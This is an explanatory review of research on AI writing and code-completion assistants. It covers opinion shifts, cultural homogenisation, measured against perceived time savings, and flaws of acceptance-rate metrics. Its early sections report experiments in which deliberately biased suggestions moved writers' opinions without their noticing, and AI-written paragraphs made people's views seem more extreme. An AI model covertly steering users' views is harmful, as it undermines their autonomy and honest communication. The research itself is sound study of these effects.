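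Haste probably explains some of this shift. Posts by people who finished in less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But accepting whole sentences is quick, so the faster writers may have been fast because they relied on the assistant.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,291 of these sessions. Suggestions supplied about 31% of the text but shortened the writing time by only 7.5%, from 269 seconds to about 249. The researchers estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds reading and judging suggestions. The favourable and critical assistants saved almost the same amount of time, 19 and 21 seconds respectively, although they led people towards opposite conclusions.

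The team also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them. Many had started by asking themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, rather than what they thought about the topic. They felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Even a rejected suggestion could influence the text, as when one participant wrote a counterargument to a point she hadn't planned to discuss. One trained writer typed faster so that the suggestions wouldn't have time to appear, which a keystroke log would record as an increase in speed.

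Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. These people probably disagreed with the assistant from the start, so prior agreement is unlikely to explain their shift. Warnings before or after the task didn't reduce the effect, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

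The two experimental teams share members, so an independent replication would still be valuable. If the result holds, acceptance rates and keystroke savings don't capture all of a suggestion's influence, and neither does a reward like that of Chitnis and colleagues, which counts an unaccepted suggestion only as a delay.

### Writing that becomes more alike

The assistants in the experiments above were biased on purpose. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) instead used GPT-4o without telling it to favour any culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write a message asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, and others saw inline suggestions of up to ten words.

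With suggestions, the average task took Indian participants 180 seconds instead of 278, and Americans 161 instead of 232. But the two groups' texts became more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. A statistical model predicted the writer's country correctly 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them. For the email to the boss, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

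The email is weak evidence that writers lost something they valued, because people often want a formal request to sound like others. The essays are more worrying. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions tended to describe its religious meaning and rituals, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The share of Indian participants who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

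Suggestions don't always change the text. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) tested predictive text that pushed the characters in people's stories towards gender stereotypes or away from them. Suggestions that fitted the stereotypes had no significant effect compared with no suggestions, apparently because people already leaned towards the stereotypes. Suggestions that went against the stereotypes shifted the stories somewhat, but stereotypical characters still outnumbered the others. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes findings on this kind of influence as mixed and points out that an assistant without measurable bias has none to pass on.

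### Whether writers wanted the change

People may still want a text that a language model has changed. In the experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had no access to one. The paper concludes that the generated essays fail to convey people's actual opinions, but the shares alone don't establish that. Some participants may have changed their minds, or, if participants chose how much to rely on the model, those with weak opinions may have relied on it most.

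Most of these experiments didn't ask writers whether they endorsed the result. Agarwal and colleagues asked only about people's background and values, so their data can't show whether the Indian participants minded the change. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were balanced and whether they had influenced the argument. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that it was one-sided, and about 20% thought it had influenced them. These answers show that many writers were unaware of the influence, but not whether they would have objected to it.

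In interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one person recognised that their post had drifted from a neutral position and was content with that. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Such answers are hard to interpret because the suggestions may have changed the writers' opinions as well as their text. A writer whose opinion has changed will judge the text by her new opinion, so her approval is weak evidence of what she would have wanted beforehand.

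*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by having people state their opinions before the AI wrote anything. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph based on what they had provided, and they could edit it until it reflected their opinion. In 63% of cases, they preferred this paragraph to their own. Saving time can't have been the reason, because they had already written theirs. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better.

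The researchers then showed the paragraphs to about 10,000 readers without telling them which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, readers rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. When writers rated how acceptable such changes were from 0 to 100, they gave 81 to AI making their writing clearer, but only 35 to AI making their political views seem more extreme. Their stated preferences therefore conflicted with their choice of paragraph.

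To test whether writers were unaware of these effects, the team warned some members of a new group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. They may have thought clearer writing was worth some exaggeration. Or they may have missed the exaggeration, because a general warning doesn't tell writers whether a particular paragraph exaggerates their opinion. Exaggeration is even harder to notice when people accept suggestions sentence by sentence, because they never see the text they would have written alone.

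Röttger and colleagues also trained models to select paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's own position. This reduced the distortions that people objected to but made people less willing to accept the text. A designer who judged the models by how often writers accepted their text would therefore undo a correction that writers had said they wanted.

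## Experiments with programmers: measured time and perceived time

Programming is well suited to comparing the time people save with the time they think they save. Tasks last from a few minutes to several hours, so an assistant can noticeably change how long they take. Researchers can record when a programmer finishes and then ask her how much time she thinks the assistant saved. Automatic tests and reviews by other programmers check that the finished code meets a standard, so the times are easier to compare than in the writing experiments, where suggestions changed the text.

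In the early experiments, people often liked an assistant that didn't measurably speed them up. In the best-known trial, they believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The tools have improved so quickly that these results are now better evidence about people's judgement than about AI.

### An early preference for Copilot

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) asked 24 people, all but one of them students, to write one short Python program with an early version of Copilot and another with Intellisense, an older tool that completes one word of code at a time. Participants had 20 minutes for each program and could search the internet.

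Afterwards, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot and 23 found it more helpful. Yet those who finished took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five people ran out of time with Copilot and two with Intellisense. The averages exclude these people. If each unfinished program is counted as 20 minutes, Copilot's advantage almost disappears.

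Participants said Copilot gave them a starting point and spared them online searches. Even wrong code could point them in the right direction. But half the participants found its code hard to understand and change, and in three of the five failures, wrong code led to long debugging. Seven people said Copilot could save time. The experiment was too small to show whether they were right, since it could easily have missed a saving of a minute or two per program.

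### Helpfulness and speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no assistant, and the others used one of several language models through either autocomplete or a chat window. The table covers three of the models, with times averaged over autocomplete and chat.

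| | No assistant | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 400 s | 410 s | 336 s | 322 s |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | – | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | – | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama model, yet they rated it lowest and accepted the fewest of its suggestions. The comparison is clearest in the chat version, where they were about 23% faster with the larger model. Over half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete complained that it ignored the context of their code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. The low ratings may be reasonable, because irrelevant suggestions and slow replies are annoying even when people finish the task sooner.

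Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. The evidence for this is weak, because the study compared only a handful of models, GPT-3.5 did best on all three measures, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that participants rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either. Each participant used only one assistant, so nobody had to choose between a faster one and a more pleasant one.

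### A slowdown that felt like a saving

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, directly measured the gap between actual and perceived time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

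For each task, such as fixing a bug, the developer forecast how long it would take her with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether she could use AI. When it was allowed, she could use any AI tool or none, and most developers chose the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025. She recorded her working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because the developers had defined their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

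The researchers defined the effect of AI as

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and used the forecasts to correct for differences in difficulty. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The next table applies the estimates to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
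| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

After working with and without AI, the developers still thought it had cut their time by a fifth. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well, and they had recorded the measured times themselves, so they weren't bad judges of time in general. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is hard to judge because nobody does the same task both ways. Each developer completed about 15 tasks of varying length, and a 19% difference would be hard to notice across them.

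Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its proposals, and one developer spent at least an hour on an attempt that he then threw away. Waiting takes little effort, so it may not have felt like lost time, but it made up only 4% of the total.

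*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 96 Google engineers were given a set task. In contrast to METR's result, it estimates that AI reduced the time the task took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Both results could be right, because METR's developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. They also seem to have slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their figure to unfamiliar code or to later tools.

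### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
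| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a saving, but neither rules out a slowdown. The researchers consider them unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

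An invented example shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and a tenth task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. AI cuts her total time for all ten roughly in half, from 38 hours to 19.1. If she keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the researchers will find a saving of only 5%.

For this reason, Becker and colleagues think the true time saving is probably larger than their estimates. They may be wrong if developers can't tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and in the first trial developers were wrong even about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down on average. But someone who overrates AI on every task may still know which tasks it helps with most, so the researchers' interpretation seems more likely. Some developers also now hand a task to an AI agent and work on something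 else while it runs, which makes it unclear how much of their time the task took.

This is METR's newest experimental estimate of time per task, and it describes tools that are about a year old. The 19% slowdown is even older and doesn't describe current tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more recent but covers the broader question of how much AI is speeding up research and development at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

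The refusals are evidence of what developers want. Some developers turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing because they would have had to do half the tasks without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison could reflect a wish to save time, effort, or both.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it, depending on how METR phrased the question. The answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. She could count this as nine hours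 saved, even if the dashboard is of little use and she would never have built it by hand.

Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be accurate, but METR suspects the survey answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time, reported the smallest gains.

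### More code, but fewer finished products

Instead of relying on self-reports, researchers can measure output, but they then have to choose a proxy for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer called in June 2025 for productivity to double within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the code.

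In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use.

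Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. But developers' faster work meant that each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. As automated review took over, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses some defects and code that is hard to maintain.

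The increase was 44% in projects started since 2022. In older ones it was only 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's early result, since the developers in that study also worked on large, mature projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar users a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

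The paper attributes the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both count equally at a given stage and both start at 1, then

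output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code without adding any human effort would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) also find a bottleneck in code review, using data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

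A programmer may therefore be right that AI saves her hours of coding, even if her project takes almost as long to finish. Counts of pull requests and releases don't measure whether she likes working this way.

### Why someone might prefer a slower tool

A programmer who chooses a tool that slows her down may be misjudging how long her work takes, trading speed for easier work, or expecting to get faster with practice. The evidence is strongest for misjudged time. Developers in METR's first trial could ignore AI whenever they liked, so they should have avoided the slowdown if they cared only about speed and knew how AI affected it. Becker and colleagues think overoptimism about AI may have led the developers to use it too much.

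There is less evidence on effort. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, and the researchers doubt that misjudged time alone can explain this. But a developer who wrongly believes that a tool makes her faster also has reason to keep it, so the figure doesn't show whether developers kept Cursor because it saved effort or because they misjudged the time. METR paid the developers by the hour, so they didn't lose money by working more slowly.

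Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours was faster with AI. Another later told the researchers that he had over 100 hours of earlier experience, and AI had slowed him down. Including him reduces the estimated time saving for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. In the study by He and colleagues, however, output grew with accumulated use. Practice could be the reason, but the models also improved during those months, and productive developers may use AI more.

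To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show developers their own measured times and then let them choose whether to use the tool on their next tasks. Each person would need to do many more than 15 tasks, because otherwise random variation would hide the difference. Those who had only misjudged the time should drop the slower tool. The researchers could then pay the rest a fixed sum per task. A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task she could finish in 100 for the same fee is giving up 19 minutes for something other than speed. If she does so even on her last few tasks with the tool, she can't be hoping to benefit from practice, so ease is the likelier reason.

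Researchers could also test the hope that programmers get faster with AI over time by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without it for several months. They would need to track speed without AI too, because if people's own skills faded, AI would seem to save more time even though nobody had become faster with it.

Programmers and their employers may disagree about a tool that makes work slower but easier. A programmer on a fixed salary enjoys the easier day, while her employer pays for the extra minutes. A faster tool may benefit only the employer. If the employer then expects twice as many pull requests, the programmer may have no more free time than before, and her colleagues have more code to review.

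The employer has a reasonable claim to decide how much delay it will pay for, but task times alone don't show how tiring the work is or how much reviewing it creates. The amount programmers would pay for a tool is also an incomplete guide. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The researchers consider this weak evidence, partly because the value of an employee's extra output goes mainly to the employer. They suggest asking employers the same question, and taking the tools away from some respondents for a month so that the answers have consequences.

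## Usage records from phones and code editors

In METR's second trial, many developers refused to do half their tasks without AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying records of what people type and accept in the tools they already use, and these records can cover thousands of people. But people decide for themselves when to use suggestions, so it is hard to separate the effects of suggestions from the reasons people use them.

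### Slow suggestions or slow typists?

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) uses records from 37,370 volunteers who visited a website to test their typing. Each person copied 15 sentences on their own phone with their usual keyboard. The website couldn't directly detect when someone picked a suggestion, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in the text. When they checked this method against screen recordings of 15 people, it caught 71 of 87 picks.

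| Typing aids used during the test | Words per minute (everyone) | Words per minute (US subsample) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Suggestions only | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Autocorrection only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Suggestions and autocorrection | 35.7 | 37.3 |

The subsample consists of 1,475 Americans chosen to match the US population by age, gender and type of phone. The gap between suggestions and no aid is wider in this group, but it could be due to chance.

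Nobody assigned these people to their typing aids, and they differed in other ways, so the table doesn't establish that keyboards should correct more and suggest less. Volunteers in their teens typed 39.6 words per minute, and those in their fifties typed 26.3. People who typed with two fingers averaged 37.7, compared with 29.2 for those who used one. If older or one-fingered typists pick more suggestions, using suggestions will be associated with slow typing even if suggestions don't slow anyone down.

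Autocorrection has the opposite problem, because the researchers could detect it only when it changed a word, which it usually does only after a typing mistake. Someone who types fast and relies on autocorrection to fix mistakes is therefore more likely to count as a user of it than a slow, careful typist with the same settings.

*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (Lehmann, Kornecki and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the records of 15,162 of these volunteers to separate how fast people type unaided from the effect of suggestions. It calculated each person's "natural speed" from lowercase letters in common words of fewer than five letters, where there is little reason to look at the suggestion bar. It then compared 4,396 people who had picked more than five suggestions with 3,926 who had picked none.

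Slower typists used suggestions more. The people who used them had a natural speed of 5.2 keystrokes per second, compared with 6.1 for the others. Their overall speed, which includes spaces, corrections and selecting suggestions, was 3.2 keystrokes per second, compared with 4.2. The difference in natural speed explains more than half of this gap. After accounting for it, people who used suggestions were still slower by 0.43 keystrokes per second, or about 12% below what their natural speed would predict.

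Lehmann and colleagues also examined which actions took the time. Even when they counted only letters typed by hand, people who used suggestions were 0.12 keystrokes per second slower than expected, perhaps because they kept glancing at the suggestion bar. The gap widened to 0.74 when the researchers included selecting suggestions. It narrowed to 0.43 when they added everything else, such as spaces and corrections, so suggestions may save time when people fix mistakes.

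Suggestions may not cause the whole 12% gap. Someone who finds long words difficult will type them slowly and want help with them, and her speed on short, common words won't reveal this. The measure may also exaggerate the loss, because it seems to count a picked word as one keystroke however many letters it supplies. Someone who picks one word in ten saves about 4% of her keystrokes, so this way of counting could account for about a third of the gap.

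Still, a loss of roughly this size is plausible. In Quinn and Zhai's laboratory experiment, suggestions reduced typing speed by 14%, from 3.09 to 2.66 characters per second. The researchers controlled which keyboard people used, so the slowdown can't be due to slow typists choosing suggestions.

### What people use suggestions for

To find out what people gain from suggestions if not speed, Lehmann and colleagues sorted the picks into eight strategies.

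| Strategy | Example | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Type "wat" and pick "watch" | 60.6% |
| Correction | Type "abliity" and pick "ability" | 28.3% |
| Prediction | Pick a word before typing any of it | 3.7% |
| Contraction | Type "cant" and pick "can't" | 2.6% |
| Capitalisation | Type "bob" and pick "Bob" | 2.5% |
| Inserting a space | Type "thereis" and pick "there is" | 0.4% |
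| Fix-up | Type "press", delete the last letter and pick "president" | 0.4% |
| Select and modify | Pick "apples" and change it to "apple" | 5.0% (overlaps with the others) |

The rarer strategies matter more than their shares suggest, because they apply to few words. When people picked a suggestion for a word like "can't", almost half the time they did it just to add the apostrophe. They also used suggestions for long and unusual words, completing 25% of 14-letter words this way, compared with 0.8% of four-letter words.

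Unlike the idealised user in simulations, people therefore don't accept every correct word they see. The researchers compare the suggestion bar to a toolbar that people consult for words that are awkward to type. Some uses, such as getting ideas, must be missing from the list because the volunteers were copying sentences.

The paper proposes that keyboards should multiply the probability that a word is right by the probability that the typist would pick it, for example if someone has typed "I love mu".

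| Candidate | Chance that it is right | Chance of a pick if it is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| my | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| music | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| musicals | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |

An ordinary keyboard would put "my" first, but one tuned to maximise picks would put "musicals" first because people rarely bother to pick a two-letter word. This change would probably make the suggestion bar more useful, but it assumes that people pick suggestions when doing so is good for them.

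### Preference, habit or mistake?

Li and Feit's eye-tracking study tests that assumption more directly. Its participants used suggestions every day, and they both composed and copied text. They didn't pick a suggestion in 68% of their checks, but the software caused only about half of these failures. In 43.6% of cases, people looked at the correct suggestion and then typed the word themselves. That figure probably refers to the failed checks, which would make such cases about 30% of all checks.

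Li and Feit conclude that people's checking is poorly matched to how well the software performs and slows their typing. But a failed check isn't always a waste. A typist may check to confirm a spelling, as the simulated typist in Li and Feit's later model often did, and people can look at a word without reading it.

People who keep using suggestions that slow them down may prefer the easier typing, check the suggestion bar out of habit, or wrongly believe that it saves them time. Typists who leave out an apostrophe and then add it with one tap seem to prefer the easier typing, because they know where to find the correction. Checking the bar seems more like a habit when someone sees the right word there and types it out anyway.

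The typing test provides some evidence that people lose time to suggestions by mistake. The volunteers had come to find out how fast they could type, and the instructions told them to type as quickly and accurately as possible. Some may still have cared about effort, but it seems more likely that many of those who lost time thought suggestions were helping, or picked them without thinking. Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether slow typists are trying and failing to speed up, or care less about speed than about effort.

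The data might help to settle this, because the website showed people their updated speed after every sentence. If people who had overrated suggestions learned from this, they should have picked fewer towards the end of the test. Fifteen sentences may be too few to learn from, since some are harder than others, but Palin and colleagues have published the records, so researchers could check.

The best keyboard design depends on which explanation is right. If people prefer suggestions despite the delay, the designer should leave the feature as it is. If people check suggestions out of habit and gain nothing, that is a reason to show suggestions only when they are likely to be right. If people wrongly believe that suggestions save them time, that is a reason to tell them how long picking a word takes them. All three kinds of typist may leave the feature on for years and produce the same log.

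### What an accepted line of code is worth

Makers of code editors have relied heavily on acceptance rate, partly because of early research at GitHub. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to four weeks of their usage records. Users rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity.

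Of all the measures they tried, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24. This weak relationship accounts for about 6% of the differences in score between users. Persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that stay in the code, did worse than the researchers had expected. The share still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with the score. On average, users left only 46% of accepted suggestions unchanged for that long.

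Ziegler and colleagues concluded that a rough suggestion a programmer can rework may be as useful as a correct but obvious line. This fits what participants in early Copilot experiments said about getting a starting point. The correlation could also arise because people who like Copilot accept its suggestions more readily and rate it more highly, however much it helps them. The score measures perceived productivity, so it may also include the kind of misjudgement that METR found when it timed programmers.

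Acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much code a suggestion supplies or how long the programmer spends checking it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a designer could raise the rate by splitting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Suppose a programmer accepts one suggestion in four. After the change, she accepts both halves of the good one and rejects the first half of each of the other three. Her acceptance rate rises from 25% to 40% (two out of five), although she gets the same code and has to press Tab one more time.

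*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, names the GitHub research as one reason acceptance rate became a common measure of productivity. The GitHub team had advised against using it alone. Doing so could, for example, lead a company to neglect less common programming languages, since improving suggestions in the popular ones raises the overall rate fastest. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) also concludes, from developers' accounts, that one or two measures aren't enough. Developers said, for example, that AI code takes mental effort to fit into their own and that colleagues have to review it.

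The acceptance rate also depends on the developer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. The two best predictors of whether a developer would accept a suggestion were the version of the editor and how often that developer had accepted suggestions before. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions, even though newer versions generally ran newer models. Developers who hadn't updated their editors may have been more willing to accept suggestions. A difference in acceptance rates between two groups of users may therefore reflect differences in the users more than in the suggestions.

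### The value of a suggestion in seconds

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from time instead. If the editor shows nothing, the programmer has to write the code herself. If it shows a suggestion, she first checks it. Then she either accepts and edits it, or rejects it and writes the code after all. She may also have to wait for the suggestion to appear. If p is the probability that she accepts, then

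time saved = writing − checking − p × editing − (1 − p) × writing − waiting

This assumes that a rejected suggestion makes the code neither easier nor harder to write, and it simplifies to

time saved = p × (writing − editing) − checking − waiting

The editor should therefore show a suggestion only if

p > (checking + waiting) / (writing − editing)

The chance of acceptance needed to make a suggestion worth showing differs from one suggestion to the next. Suppose a function takes 30 seconds to write, or 10 seconds to edit if the programmer accepts the suggested version. Accepting it saves 20 seconds of writing, but waiting for it takes one second and checking it takes three, so it is worth showing if she has more than a 4/20, or 20%, chance of accepting it. For a bracket that takes one second to type and half a second to check, with no waiting or editing, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

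To use the rule, a code editor would have to estimate every quantity in it, and Mozannar and colleagues could estimate only one. Their records covered 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft over two weeks. To estimate checking time, they tried to predict how long a programmer would take to respond to a suggestion. Their best model explained 13% of the variation, which was little better than guessing the median every time. They considered editing and writing times even harder to estimate. Waiting time is partly under the editor's control, since it can avoid generating suggestions it won't show.

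The team could predict the remaining quantity, the probability of acceptance, moderately well. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, their model would give the accepted one a higher probability about 78% of the time. The most useful predictors were the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it.

The log doesn't record what a programmer was doing when a suggestion appeared, although this information helps predict whether she will accept it. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers labelled their activity at each suggestion, such as thinking about new code or looking something up. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because it comes while she is thinking about something else.

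Whenever the programmer pauses, the resulting display rule uses a first model to predict from her code and recent behaviour whether she would accept a suggestion. If the model is confident enough, its prediction determines whether to show one, without using the suggestion itself. Otherwise Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model determines whether to show it. The designers set the thresholds so that programmers would have rejected nearly all the hidden suggestions.

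### A higher rate from fewer suggestions

The team tested the rule on past records by working out which suggestions it would have hidden. The next table gives the results per 100 suggestions that programmers originally saw. The last two rows are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | No filter | Milder filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 0 | 25.3 | 52.9 |
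| Share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | – | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Accepted suggestions that remain | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

The paper gives an acceptance rate of 45.6% for the stricter filter but says this is probably too high. Even at 38%, the rate has risen by more than two thirds, but programmers have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

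Whether they would be better off depends on the quantities that the team couldn't estimate. Programmers had accepted about 9% of the suggestions hidden by the stricter filter. By the formula above, hiding these suggestions saves time overall only if waiting for and checking a typical one takes more than 9% of the time that an accepted one saves. If an accepted suggestion saves 20 seconds, the filter helps when waiting and checking take four seconds but wastes time when they take one second, even though the acceptance rate is 38% in both cases.

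Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and say that only a study with users could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive. They also note that their calculation ignores the usefulness of rejected suggestions, which can still give the programmer an idea, for example.

They are even more sceptical about using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. Suppose a function has seven lines and each line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The first line is right 90% of the time, but the whole function is right only 48% of the time. If the programmer accepts a suggestion only when all of it is correct, a system that maximises the acceptance rate will offer just the first line. But offering the whole function would yield about 3.3 accepted lines on average, compared with 0.9 for the single line.

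To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a model to predict acceptance and gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, each cut off at every possible point. The best choice was always the complete solution. When the model had already seen at least one line of the solution, it gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth in more than 60 of the problems. In at least 40, the highest-scoring fragment was just the first word or symbol. The researchers note that the model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short.

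### Live tests of filters

A filter can also change how people behave, and past records can't show this. JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested two kinds of filter on its users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trigger" model, which decides whether to request a suggestion from the language model, and a "filter" model, which decides whether to show the result. Both were trained on records of which suggestions people had accepted.

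The company tracked three measures. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that people accept. The cancel rate is the share they dismiss by pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere or moving the cursor. Completed code is the share of characters in a user's new code that came from suggestions.

| Model and programming language | Users with / without the model | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Completed code |
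|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 / 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 111 / 94 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 / 62 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 / 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

The changes are relative to users without the model, and an asterisk marks those that could be due to chance. In all four tests, people accepted a larger share of suggestions and dismissed a smaller share, but got less of their code from suggestions. For the filter, the fall in completed code isn't statistically significant in any one language. The trigger test had far more users, and its smaller fall is significant. This pattern fits Mozannar and colleagues' figures, which imply that a filter trained on acceptance also hides some suggestions people would have used.

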